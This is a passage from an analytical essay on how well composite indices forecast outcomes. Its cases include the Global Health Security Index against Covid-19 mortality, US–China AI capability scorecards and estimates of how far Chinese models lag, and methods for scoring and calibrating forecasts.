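Lall replies that the argument depends on markets working almost perfectly. In some industries, large producers have lower costs than small ones, or costs fall with experience. If one country enters such an industry first, a latecomer may never catch up, even if it could have done the work just as well. Countries therefore do compete for these industries. Krugman, who helped to develop this theory, accepted the point but doubted that governments could use it well. Lall considers this too pessimistic because some developing countries have succeeded.

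Lall's defence doesn't justify the indices, because both the Forum and IMD assumed that markets are mostly efficient and so didn't try to measure this kind of rivalry. Lall compares two statements about companies. "Compaq is more competitive than Dell because it sells more computers" is about two rivals, while "Compaq is more competitive than Hilton Hotels because it is growing faster" is about two companies that barely compete. The Forum's ranking is like the second statement, because every country on it could grow quickly at the same time. If every country improves, one can fall in the ranking while its own prospects get better.

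### An index that governments wanted to climb

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. The Bank ended the series in September 2021 after reviews found irregular changes to the data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and concluded that senior officials had pressed staff to improve China's position in the 2018 edition, while the Bank was seeking its members' support for a capital increase. The Bank's chief executive at the time disputed this. Staff changed a few of China's figures, which moved it from 85th to 78th.

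Seven places out of 190 would barely change a growth forecast, but the people involved evidently cared about them. Governments that care about a ranking have a reason to improve their scores in ways that don't improve their economies, so a forecaster who relies on an index should check whether the countries in it supply or influence their own data.

### The Global Health Security Index

In October 2019, a few weeks before the first known cases of Covid-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington think tank, published a ranking of how well 195 countries could handle an epidemic. It had built the ranking with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The Global Health Security Index scored countries from 0 to 100 on six categories:

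- preventing outbreaks
- detecting and reporting them
- responding quickly
- the health system
- keeping to international norms
- the "risk environment", which covers political, social and economic weaknesses

The United States came first with a score of 83.5, followed by the United Kingdom with 77.9. New Zealand tied for 35th with 54.0, and the average was about 40. The index's makers said, correctly, that no country was fully prepared, but their ranking of countries soon looked embarrassing.

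Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 OECD countries on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests as of 15 May 2020, and averaged the four ranks. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. The Netherlands, which was third in the index, came last. The correlation between the averaged ranking and the index ranking was −0.41, so countries with higher index rankings tended to do worse.

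Their measure of performance was also a rank scorecard, and its recovery data were unreliable. New Zealand's recovery rate was 124%, which means the data had more recoveries than cases. The rates for the United Kingdom and the Netherlands were under 1%, presumably because those countries weren't reporting recoveries. Both were also in the bottom third on the other three measures, so they would still have ranked poorly without the recovery column.

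Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining covid-19 performance*, found that countries with higher scores around the world also had more recorded Covid-19 deaths per person in October 2020, with a correlation of 0.35. They suggested ten reasons for the index's failure, including geography, political leadership, inequality and the lack of social security. They also noted that countries don't always use the capacities they have. The United States scored highly on training epidemiologists, for example, but politicians kept its disease agency from applying epidemiologists' science. Like the explanations for Ukraine's resistance, these reasons came after the results were known.

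### Counting the deaths differently

Preparedness could have helped even though countries with higher scores tended to record more Covid-19 deaths. Countries with good laboratories and records count more of their deaths, and in countries with weak systems the true death toll can be 50 to 100 times the recorded one. Countries with high scores also tend to be rich and have many old people, who were far more likely to die of the disease.

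Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, tried to remove both effects for 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, as estimated for 2020 and 2021 by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of Covid-19 at the American rate:

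mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (US death rate × number of people)

For example, suppose the American rate were 1 death per 1,000 people under 65 and 10 per 1,000 people over 65, and two countries each had a million people and 2,000 excess deaths. If 20% of the first country's people are over 65, American rates would produce 2,800 deaths there, so its ratio is 0.71. If 5% of the second country's people are over 65, American rates would produce 1,450, so its ratio is 1.38. The two countries have the same overall death rate, but the second did about twice as badly given the ages of its people.

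The correlation between the index and excess deaths was +0.11 before the age adjustment, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths than their age structure would suggest. Ledesma and colleagues used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out during the pandemic and so wasn't a real forecast, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

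The relationship disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates of excess deaths with those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* and allowed for income. The three sets of estimates differ because many countries, especially in Africa and Asia, don't register deaths reliably, so modellers have to estimate the missing deaths. In countries that score below 40 on the index, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too much on reported deaths, which would hide the failures of badly prepared countries. That may be right, but IHME's estimates for these countries also come from a statistical model. If that model uses the quality of a health system to estimate deaths, it builds in some of the relationship that the study found.

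Five of the eight authors worked for institutions that build the index, including three at the Nuclear Threat Initiative. They declared no competing interests. To their credit, they reported the failure to replicate in the paper's abstract, but an independent team should repeat the analysis.

### One indicator against the whole index

Ledesma and colleagues also checked the parts of the index separately. These are the correlations with the age-adjusted mortality ratio, where a more negative number means a better prediction:

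| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness (one item in the risk environment) | −0.60 |
| Risk environment | −0.59 |
| **Whole index** | **−0.39** |
| Rapid response | −0.34 |
| Prevention | −0.32 |
| Health system | −0.29 |
| Detection and reporting | −0.25 |
| International norms | −0.21 |

The whole index predicted results less accurately than one of its six categories, and less accurately than a single item within that category. Adding weaker factors diluted the strong one, as Dawes's formula for equally weighted sums would predict. If scores and results followed bell curves, the whole index would pick the better-performing country from a random pair about 63% of the time, compared with about 71% for government effectiveness.

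Some of the gap may be luck, because Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures and the best of 57 will usually look better than it is. But a five-point higher score for government effectiveness, which covers how well a government makes and carries out policy, was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower whether or not they adjusted for income. For the whole index, the same difference was associated with a ratio 0.29 lower without the adjustment and 0.21 lower with it, so part of the index's link to lower mortality reflected wealth. The risk environment was also the only category that still predicted fewer deaths when they used the WHO's and *The Economist*'s figures.

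The risk environment category would also have given a better forecast for the United States, which ranked 19th on it in 2019 but first on four of the other five categories. In the 2021 edition, the United States ranked 30th on risk environment among 57 high-income countries, and 40 of the 57 had lower mortality ratios than it did. A forecaster in 2019 could have seen the low risk environment mark, but the four first places masked it in the total.

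### Should a preparedness index predict anything?

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that predicting outcomes is the wrong test for preparedness scores, which exist to find gaps, such as a missing laboratory network, so that governments and donors can fill them. Leadership and public trust may matter more in a pandemic, but governments can't hold one another to account for them as they can for laboratories. Stoto and colleagues also doubt that one number, such as total deaths, can measure success, because countries also wanted to limit damage to jobs and schools, and they often did well in one phase and badly in another.

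This is a fair defence of the index as a checklist. Ledesma and colleagues agree that its measures were "not intended to serve as a predictive model". But a total score, which a list of gaps doesn't need, makes people more likely to read the ranking as a forecast. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international panel that reviews readiness for health emergencies, said that the ultimate test of preparedness is an effective response. If filling a gap doesn't lead to better results, donors should spend their money on something else.

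Stoto and colleagues describe the capacities in the index as necessary for a good response, but not sufficient. If so, a well-prepared country may still do badly, as the United States did, but a country that lacks one of these capacities should almost never do well. Vietnam, which ranked 50th with a score of 49.1, had very few cases and deaths in 2020, but its score was above the world average, so it is not much of a counterexample. The claim has to be tested on countries that scored below 40, and those are the countries where IHME and WHO estimates of deaths differ most.

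## What have AI scorecards predicted, and what happened?

Researchers have published comparisons of the United States and China in AI since at least 2018, and there are now enough test results for AI models to check what those comparisons implied. No single event has tested the AI scorecards the way the pandemic tested the preparedness index.

### Two tables from 2018

Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built one of the early indices. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, named four drivers of AI development and gave each country its share of the world total on each, much as CINC does for military resources. The AI Potential Index is the plain average of the four:

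| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI | AI companies; investment from 2012 to 2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
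| **Index** | | **17** | **33** |

Ding called the index a first-cut estimate and wrote that China's AI capabilities were about half of America's. Axios reported this comparison of resources as one of quality in *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says*. A country with half as many researchers and companies doesn't necessarily build systems that are half as good.

Ding also used the index to test the view of Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, that China's lead in data would outweigh its other deficits. Ding calculated that data would have to count more than four times as much as each other driver for China to draw level. Based on the figures in the table, the break-even point is about 5.2 times.

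The United States and China have stayed in the order Ding's index gave them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one scale. Epoch AI found that every leading model on that scale since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. This is only weak support for Ding's index, because a random guess between two countries would be right half the time.

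Some of the measurements became outdated. China received 11.3% of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2016 and 48% in 2017, ahead of the United States' 38%. By 2024, private AI investment in the United States was nearly 12 times China's. Ding also scored hardware partly by the funding of companies that make reprogrammable chips, although developers train AI mostly on graphics processors. Ding knew this, and noted that four of the top ten American chip-makers specialised in graphics processors and none of the top ten Chinese ones did. The index used figures available for both countries, which weren't always the most relevant ones.

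In the same year, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's operations in China, published *AI Superpowers*. Lee divided AI into four kinds and estimated each country's share of the two countries' combined capability, both in 2018 and five years later:

| Kind of AI | US–China in 2018 | US–China five years on |
|---|---|---|
| Internet (such as recommending videos) | 50–50 | 40–60 |
| Business (such as approving loans) | 90–10 | 70–30 |
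| Perception (such as recognising faces) | 40–60 | 20–80 |
| Autonomous (such as driverless cars) | 90–10 | 50–50 |

Averaging the rows puts the United States ahead by 67.5 to 32.5 in 2018 and China ahead by 55 to 45 in 2023, though Lee didn't average them.

Parts of the table look reasonable in hindsight. TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, became one of the world's most popular apps, and by 2023 both Waymo in the United States and Baidu in China ran driverless taxis. But Lee's shares have no unit, so nobody can say whether autonomous AI stood at 50–50 or 70–30 that year. The table also has no row for chatbots that can write and reason about almost anything, which became the centre of the contest when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Lee thought AI was moving from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, which would favour China's data and entrepreneurs. He did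 not list computing power among his four building blocks of an AI superpower.

### Why recent indices disagree

The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, scores 25 countries in AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology. The United States scores higher than China in all five, so it ranks above China overall whatever weights a reader gives the sectors. The default weights, such as 35% for semiconductors and 25% for AI, come from experts' ratings of qualities like geopolitical significance and supply-chain risk. These weights reflect how much each sector matters to a strategist, so they are preferences rather than predictions.

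Within AI, the weights could matter more, because China leads on two of the eight components, data and human capital. Rosenbach and colleagues give the most weight to economic resources and human capital, which they measure by the number of high-impact scientific papers. Ding had instead counted AI experts and found twice as many in the United States as in China, so which country leads on human capital depends on the measure.

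The tracker run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, consists almost entirely of this kind of research count. It uses the most highly cited papers in each technology, and its 2025 edition put China ahead in 66 of 74. By contrast, Stanford's Vibrancy Tool, which includes investment and infrastructure, gave the United States about twice China's score in 2025.

Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, found a much smaller American lead, 68.1 to 59.4. Their index has seven dimensions, none of which is computing power. These are the points each country earned:

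| Dimension | Weight | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| AI for science | 10% | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Social impact | 10% | 4.1 | 7.0 |

Policy and governance accounts for 3.6 points of the United States' 8.7-point lead over China. Li and Yin scored the United States higher there partly because its federal and state governments had become much more active in making AI laws. This activity may be good for citizens, but it is hard to see how it would help a company build a better model. China would lead overall if social impact, which covers how widely people use AI, had a weight above about 31% instead of 10%.

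The indices differ far more in what they count than in the facts they report, so each could be right about what it measures. China publishes more highly cited papers and installs more industrial robots. The United States has more money, more advanced chips and the best models. ASPI's index is built on papers and therefore puts China ahead. So does the 2026 Fierce Network index, which concentrates on infrastructure and industrial use. Stanford's index puts the United States far ahead because it includes money.

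In the Belfer index, Rosenbach and colleagues did make one judgement about the quality of AI, placing China and Europe roughly level and well behind the United States. On Epoch AI's scale, though, an update of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 141.8 in May 2025, and Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released that month, scored 134.9. The best American model at the time scored about 147, so the Chinese model was closer to it than to Mistral's.

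### How far behind are Chinese models?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of the company before it wiped a trillion dollars off American technology stocks. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's scale, against 142.7 for OpenAI's o1, which had come out a month earlier. An analyst adding up national totals would have had no reason to single out DeepSeek, a small company with few chips by American standards.

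*US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), Caixin Global's summary of Stanford's annual AI Index, reports a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026. The figure uses ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Like chess ratings, Arena ratings have no true zero, so a percentage of a rating means very little. If the leader's rating is 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and voters prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes.

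China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. Stanford had already put the gap at 2.7% in March, so the two must be measuring it differently.

Nearly equal percentages can also hide a long delay. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* averages four tests, with the best result of each era set to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5, and DeepSeek-V3, which came out seven months later, scored 94.1.

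Time is easier to interpret, though it too depends on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes measuring the lag from the frontier model just below the follower, from the one just above it, or from a smooth trend line through the frontier.

Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released on 6 November 2025, scored 145.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored slightly less on 31 March and OpenAI's o3 slightly more on 16 April, so Kimi was about seven months behind on either of the first two options. But the best American model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, led it by only 5.3 points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 5.3 points is four and a half months of progress. Kimi's score also has a margin of error from 142.8 to 147.0, which stretches the first estimate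 to almost 11 months.

The most recent estimates vary for similar reasons. Many compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The best open-weight models have lately been Chinese, so their lag is a reasonable estimate of China's. But Chinese companies also have closed models, so China's true lag could be shorter.

| Who estimated it | What they compared | Lag |
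|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) | Length of tasks that open-weight models can do | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Open-weight models on cybersecurity tasks | 6 to 7 months |
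| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

CAISI's estimate is the longest partly because it used private tests. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on them than DeepSeek's own report suggested. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on text that includes the answers.

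Assessments of Moonshot's Kimi K3 differed widely after its release in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at front-end coding on Arena. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that it was at least four months behind overall, and probably six, and thought it did better on tests than in practical use.

The evidence suggests that the best public Chinese models were three to eight months behind during 2026, and closer to three by December. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

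### A forecast that lets compute decide

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, made one of the clearest predictions about the US–China AI contest. Its *Why America Wins* puts nearly all the weight on one factor, advanced AI chips. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's supply in 2024 and China about 15%, and it expects those shares to last through 2027. Yet it forecasts that China will be only three to six months behind the United States through 2028.

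A fivefold lead in chips translates into a lead of only a few months because a country doesn't train a model with all its chips, which are spread among many companies and uses. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. The forecast assumes that China starts to pool its chips in 2026 and gives 10% of the world's compute to a single national project. The leading American company is expected to have 15% to 20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much.

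That ratio fits a lag of three to six months quite well. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. At that rate, a rival with a given amount of compute is behind by

lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

if nothing but compute matters. A ratio of 1.5 gives three to three and a half months, and a ratio of 2 gives five to six. A ratio of 5, the national one, gives 12 to 14 months.

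Leaks of methods also keep the countries close. Rivals can learn even from using one another's models, so the AI Futures Project doubts that either country can keep a large lead in algorithms. It argues that extra talent would not help China much, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a research workforce 1,000 times bigger, in which every AI worker is as good as the best human, makes progress only 25 times faster. It concludes that China having two to four times as much talent "barely even registers".

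That conclusion seems too strong. If speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, a 25-fold speed-up from 1,000 times as many researchers implies a power of about 0.47. Having two to four times as many researchers would then raise speed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9. The gain would be smaller if much of the 25-fold speed-up came from the quality of the AI workers rather than their number, but it could still matter in a contest where the forecast lead in compute is only 1.5 to 2 times.

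Unlike most scorecards, the forecast also comes with conditions that would change it, which readers can check. If AI progress is slower and the decisive period comes in the 2030s, China will have had time to make its own chips, and its larger electricity supply will count for more. Strict enforcement of American export controls would delay China's independence in chips to the late 2030s.

### How the forecast is doing

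The lag has mostly stayed in or near the forecast range. Raschka's figure of 93 days in December 2026 is at the bottom of the range, while CAISI's figure of eight months in the spring is above it. The AI Futures Project didn't say which tests should measure the lag or how confident it was in the forecast, so both defenders and critics can choose tests that favour their view.

The reasoning behind the number has held up less well. By late 2026, there was no public sign that China had pooled its chips in one national project. Gul contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all have models near the top of the rankings. If the leading American company still has 5 to 15 times the compute of any of these Chinese companies, the formula above gives a lag of one to two years. The measured lag is much shorter,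 so something other than compute must be closing most of the gap.

Copying is one possible explanation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which can save much of the cost of discovering how to produce them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a Chinese campaign to extract American capabilities this way, alongside chip smuggling and remote access to foreign hardware. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) counters that distillation is widely accepted in the industry. Legitimate or not, distillation can explain a short lag more easily than an overtaking, because it needs a stronger model to copy.

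Chinese chips are another possible explanation. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Meituan, best known for food delivery, claimed to have trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese processors. The technology analyst Paul Triolo said this would have been inconceivable when the United States introduced its export controls in October 2022. But he also told Egypt Independent that the problem for Chinese developers is that "they can't get the volume". One such model would show that Chinese chips work, but not that China has enough of them. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, which Beijing was slow to let in. Large imports would undermine the forecast's assumption that chip shares stay the same.

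Kyle Chan, testifying to a US congressional committee in April 2026, still named access to compute as the main constraint on Chinese labs, along with limited capital. That supports the AI Futures Project's choice of factor, but it is uncertain how many months of lead a given advantage in compute produces.

The yearly State of AI Report has been tracking a simpler forecast that is easier to judge, about whether a Chinese model would take the lead on public leaderboards such as Arena. Chinese models had reached the top five on Arena's overall list, but at the last update before the report's October 2026 edition none had taken and held first place.

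### Does the company with the most compute have the best model?

If compute decides between countries, it should also help to decide between companies. Epoch AI's data allow a small test. Five companies released models between July and November 2025 that have both an estimate of training compute and a score:

| Model and company | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, xAI | 500 | 147.4 |
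| GPT-5, OpenAI | 66 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max, Alibaba | 15 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot | 4.2 | 145.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek | 3.6 | 138.5 |

Ranking the models by compute puts nine of the ten possible pairs in the right order. It gets the top pair wrong, putting Grok 4 first when GPT-5 scored higher with about an eighth of the compute. Scores also rise slowly with compute. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 2.4 points more, which is about two months of progress at the frontier.

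The test is limited because three of the five compute estimates are speculative and there are none for Google's or Anthropic's latest models. The missing estimate for Google matters most, since the AI Futures Project thought Google probably had the most compute of any company in the United States. From September 2024 to November 2025, Google led Epoch AI's scale for only 16 days, between the releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. It regained the lead in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, the highest score of the year.

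Google has continued to trade places with its rivals since then. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its general index but second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent. Three weeks later, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, the firm ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra above every Google model.

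Further down the table, some companies with a lot of compute trail others with much less. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Meta's newest model on Artificial Analysis' index, although Meta is one of the world's biggest buyers of AI chips. Raschka put Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi. But Amazon rents out much of its computing power, and Google doesn't use all of its chips for AI. A company's total compute, like a country's, can mislead if most of it goes to other uses.

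Compute probably matters mainly because a company needs it to get near the front. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, produced modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Companies with the most compute also tend to have the money to attract talent, so a scorecard that counts both may be counting one advantage twice. Neither helps much to predict which of the few companies with plenty of both will be first next month.

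### Leading at the frontier or spreading AI through the economy

In all of these checks, winning means having the best model. Ding has argued since 2018 that this may be the wrong outcome to measure. His 2018 report noted that China may define winning differently from the United States, and that economic benefit was the main motive for China's AI policy.

Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, argues that when a technology is useful in almost every industry, as electricity and computers are, the country that gains most is the one that spreads it most widely. That may not be the country that invented it or leads in it. Such technologies take decades to raise productivity because firms have to reorganise around them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts through more of its industry and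 became the largest economic power. In the 1980s, Japan seemed set to overtake the United States through its lead in electronics, but American firms put computers to use more widely. Ding thinks the number of ordinary engineers a country trains matters more for spreading a technology than its few best researchers.

A scorecard for the contest to deploy AI would need different factors, such as the number of factories with staff who can install it, which matters little for training the best model. The winner might also be different. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) contrasts America's bet on frontier models with China's bet on rapid deployment through its economy. Chan describes "AI Plus", a Chinese national programme to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and government. China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in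 the 30 days to 7 October 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models.

This doesn't prove that China is winning on Ding's terms. OpenRouter handles a small part of the world's AI use, and cheap models attract heavy use there. In a 2023 paper, Ding was sceptical of China's position, finding that it ranked much lower at spreading new technology than at producing it. Many Chinese firms outside the leading cities were slow to adopt even older technologies such as cloud computing.

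The AI Futures Project would object that the historical cases don't apply. It expects AI systems to speed up AI research so much in 2027 and 2028 that a lead of a few months could decide who dominates afterwards. If that happens, a slower country won't have decades to catch up by using the technology better. If AI instead spreads at the pace of electricity, a lag of three to six months at the frontier will hardly matter. People who disagree about which will happen can agree on every figure in a scorecard and still forecast different winners.

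The spread of AI is easier to measure than dominance, and the Chinese government has set targets for it. Its 2017 plan called for the core AI industry to reach an output of 1 trillion yuan by 2030, about 150 billion dollars at the time, and for related industries to reach 10 trillion yuan. The boundary between core and related industries is fuzzy, as Ding noted, but the targets do specify amounts and a date.

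## How can a scorecard be made into a tested forecast?

China's 2030 targets specify an amount and a date, which most AI scorecards don't. Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events, has a market on AI coding models that is just as easy to check. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that traders bet on which company's model will have the highest coding average on the test site LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. Later revisions to the leaderboard don't count. Nine companies have contracts, and all nine contracts pay nothing if any other company wins. That could happen, since Abacus.AI had no contract in late August but was in fifth place, with a model it had adapted from Moonshot's Kimi K3.

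### Nine steps

An analyst can turn a scorecard into a forecast of the same kind, as the four-rival example shows:

1. Define an outcome that anyone can check on a fixed date. Otherwise, people with different outcomes in mind can all claim to have been right.
2. List the rivals, and keep a share for "someone else". A list without this share gives newcomers no chance at all.
3. Keep the raw magnitudes. Ranks hide A's fivefold lead in compute and exaggerate its 9% shortfall in data.
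4. Look for dominance. B beats C and D on every factor, so no positive weights can put either of them ahead of B, and only the order of A and B needs an argument.
5. State how the inputs combine, then repeat the calculation with other assumptions. Nobody knows how well researchers can replace chips, so a forecast based on one answer will be too confident.
6. Report the share of plausible weightings under which each rival leads. If the inputs multiply, each raised to the power of its weight, A leads under 96% of all weightings. B leads only if compute's weight is below 6%, so arguing about the weights is a waste of time unless someone thinks compute hardly matters.
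7. Convert the strengths into probabilities with a contest success function, and average over the assumptions.
8. Record some simple baselines, such as equal chances for everyone, the current leader and the best single factor. If the scorecard can't beat them, its extra columns add nothing.
9. Publish the forecast, and score it when the result is in.

The table shows the probabilities from steps 5 and 7. It assumes a decisiveness exponent of 1 and unlisted rivals who are together as strong as B. (Some rows add up to 99% because of rounding.)

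| How the inputs combine | A | B | C | D | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 28% | 21% | 17% | 12% | 21% |
| They multiply | 34% | 20% | 16% | 9% | 20% |
| The scarcest binds | 61% | 12% | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| **Average** | **41%** | **18%** | **14%** | **9%** | **18%** |

The exponent is just as uncertain. If the analyst also averages over exponents of 0.2, 1 and 5, A's chance rises to 49%, and individual combinations of assumptions give chances from 22% to more than 99%. This forecast is much less confident than "A will win", but the evidence supports it.

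### What a 70% record is worth

Suppose an index names the winner of two-sided contests 70% of the time, which is roughly what the national power indices achieved for wars. An analyst who states 70% each time gets a Brier score of 0.09 for each hit and 0.49 for each miss, so the average is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

An analyst who uses the same index but gives the top scorer a 90% chance gets 0.01 for each hit and 0.81 for each miss, which averages 0.25. Giving both sides 50% also scores 0.25, so the extra confidence cancels the benefit of the index. An analyst who treats the top scorer as certain to win scores 0.30, which is worse than the 50% forecast.

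For an index with hit rate h and an analyst who always states the probability p, the average score is

h × (1 − h) + (p − h)²

The first part depends on how good the index is, and the second is a penalty for stating the wrong confidence. The analyst therefore beats a coin toss only if p is between 50% and 2h − 50%. The upper limit is 90% for a hit rate of 70%, and 78% for a hit rate of 64%, which is how often the side ahead on CINC won in Beckley's disputes.

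With more than two possible winners, the analyst adds up the squared errors for all the outcomes. A forecast that gives the five outcomes in the table equal chances always scores 0.80. The average forecast would score 0.44 if A won and 0.90 if B won, so it beats equal chances only if A wins often enough. Some researchers divide the sum by the number of outcomes, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

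A hit rate also means little without a baseline. Csurilla and Csató (2026), in *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, forecast 600 European football matches as home win, draw or away win. A forecast based only on how often each result had happened before was right 51% of the time, while models using two measures of team strength were right 56% and 58% of the time. *Prediction Without Markets* found that simple methods performed about as well as established betting and prediction markets for football, baseball and films.

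### Testing a rule on few contests

Results from a small sample depend mostly on luck. If an index really has a 70% hit rate and the analyst states a 70% probability each time, the expected advantage over a coin toss (0.04) reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 contests. Few fields have 84 contests of the same kind, but an analyst with fewer can still do four things.

The first step is to hold out the later cases. Csurilla and Csató fitted their models to all the earlier seasons, forecast the next season without updating anything, and then moved forward a year. They tested on later matches rather than a random selection because a real forecaster can't use 2024 results to predict 2021. Someone testing a power index could similarly set its weights using wars before 1945 and score them on wars since.

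An analyst can also pool similar contests. For AI, these might include separate leaderboards for coding, mathematics and robotics, or earlier races to develop a technology. But pooling can count the same evidence many times, since one company may lead the same leaderboard for several quarters in a row. Csurilla and Csató dealt with a similar problem by grouping matches between the same two teams in a season when they calculated margins of error. An analyst could likewise treat all the leaderboards in one quarter as a single group.

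Another remedy is shrinkage, which means pulling the estimated weights towards equal ones:

weight = λ × equal weight + (1 − λ) × estimated weight

Suppose a few past contests give estimated weights of 0.7 for compute, 0.4 for talent and −0.1 for data. Moving them toward equal weights with λ at 0.75 gives 0.43, 0.35 and 0.23, so data no longer counts against a rival because of an accident in a small sample. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) treats λ as a balance between the possible bias of equal weights and the estimation error of fitted ones. Estimation error shrinks as cases accumulate, so λ should fall. By Dawes's rule of thumb, estimated weights for three factors predict about as well as equal ones after about 50 cases, so 50 ÷ (50 + number of past contests) is a reasonable starting value for λ.

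Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, tested a more formal version on 20 data sets, using 50 comparisons at a time to set the weights. Their method chooses the weights that minimise

squared prediction errors + θ × squared distance from the equal-weights solution

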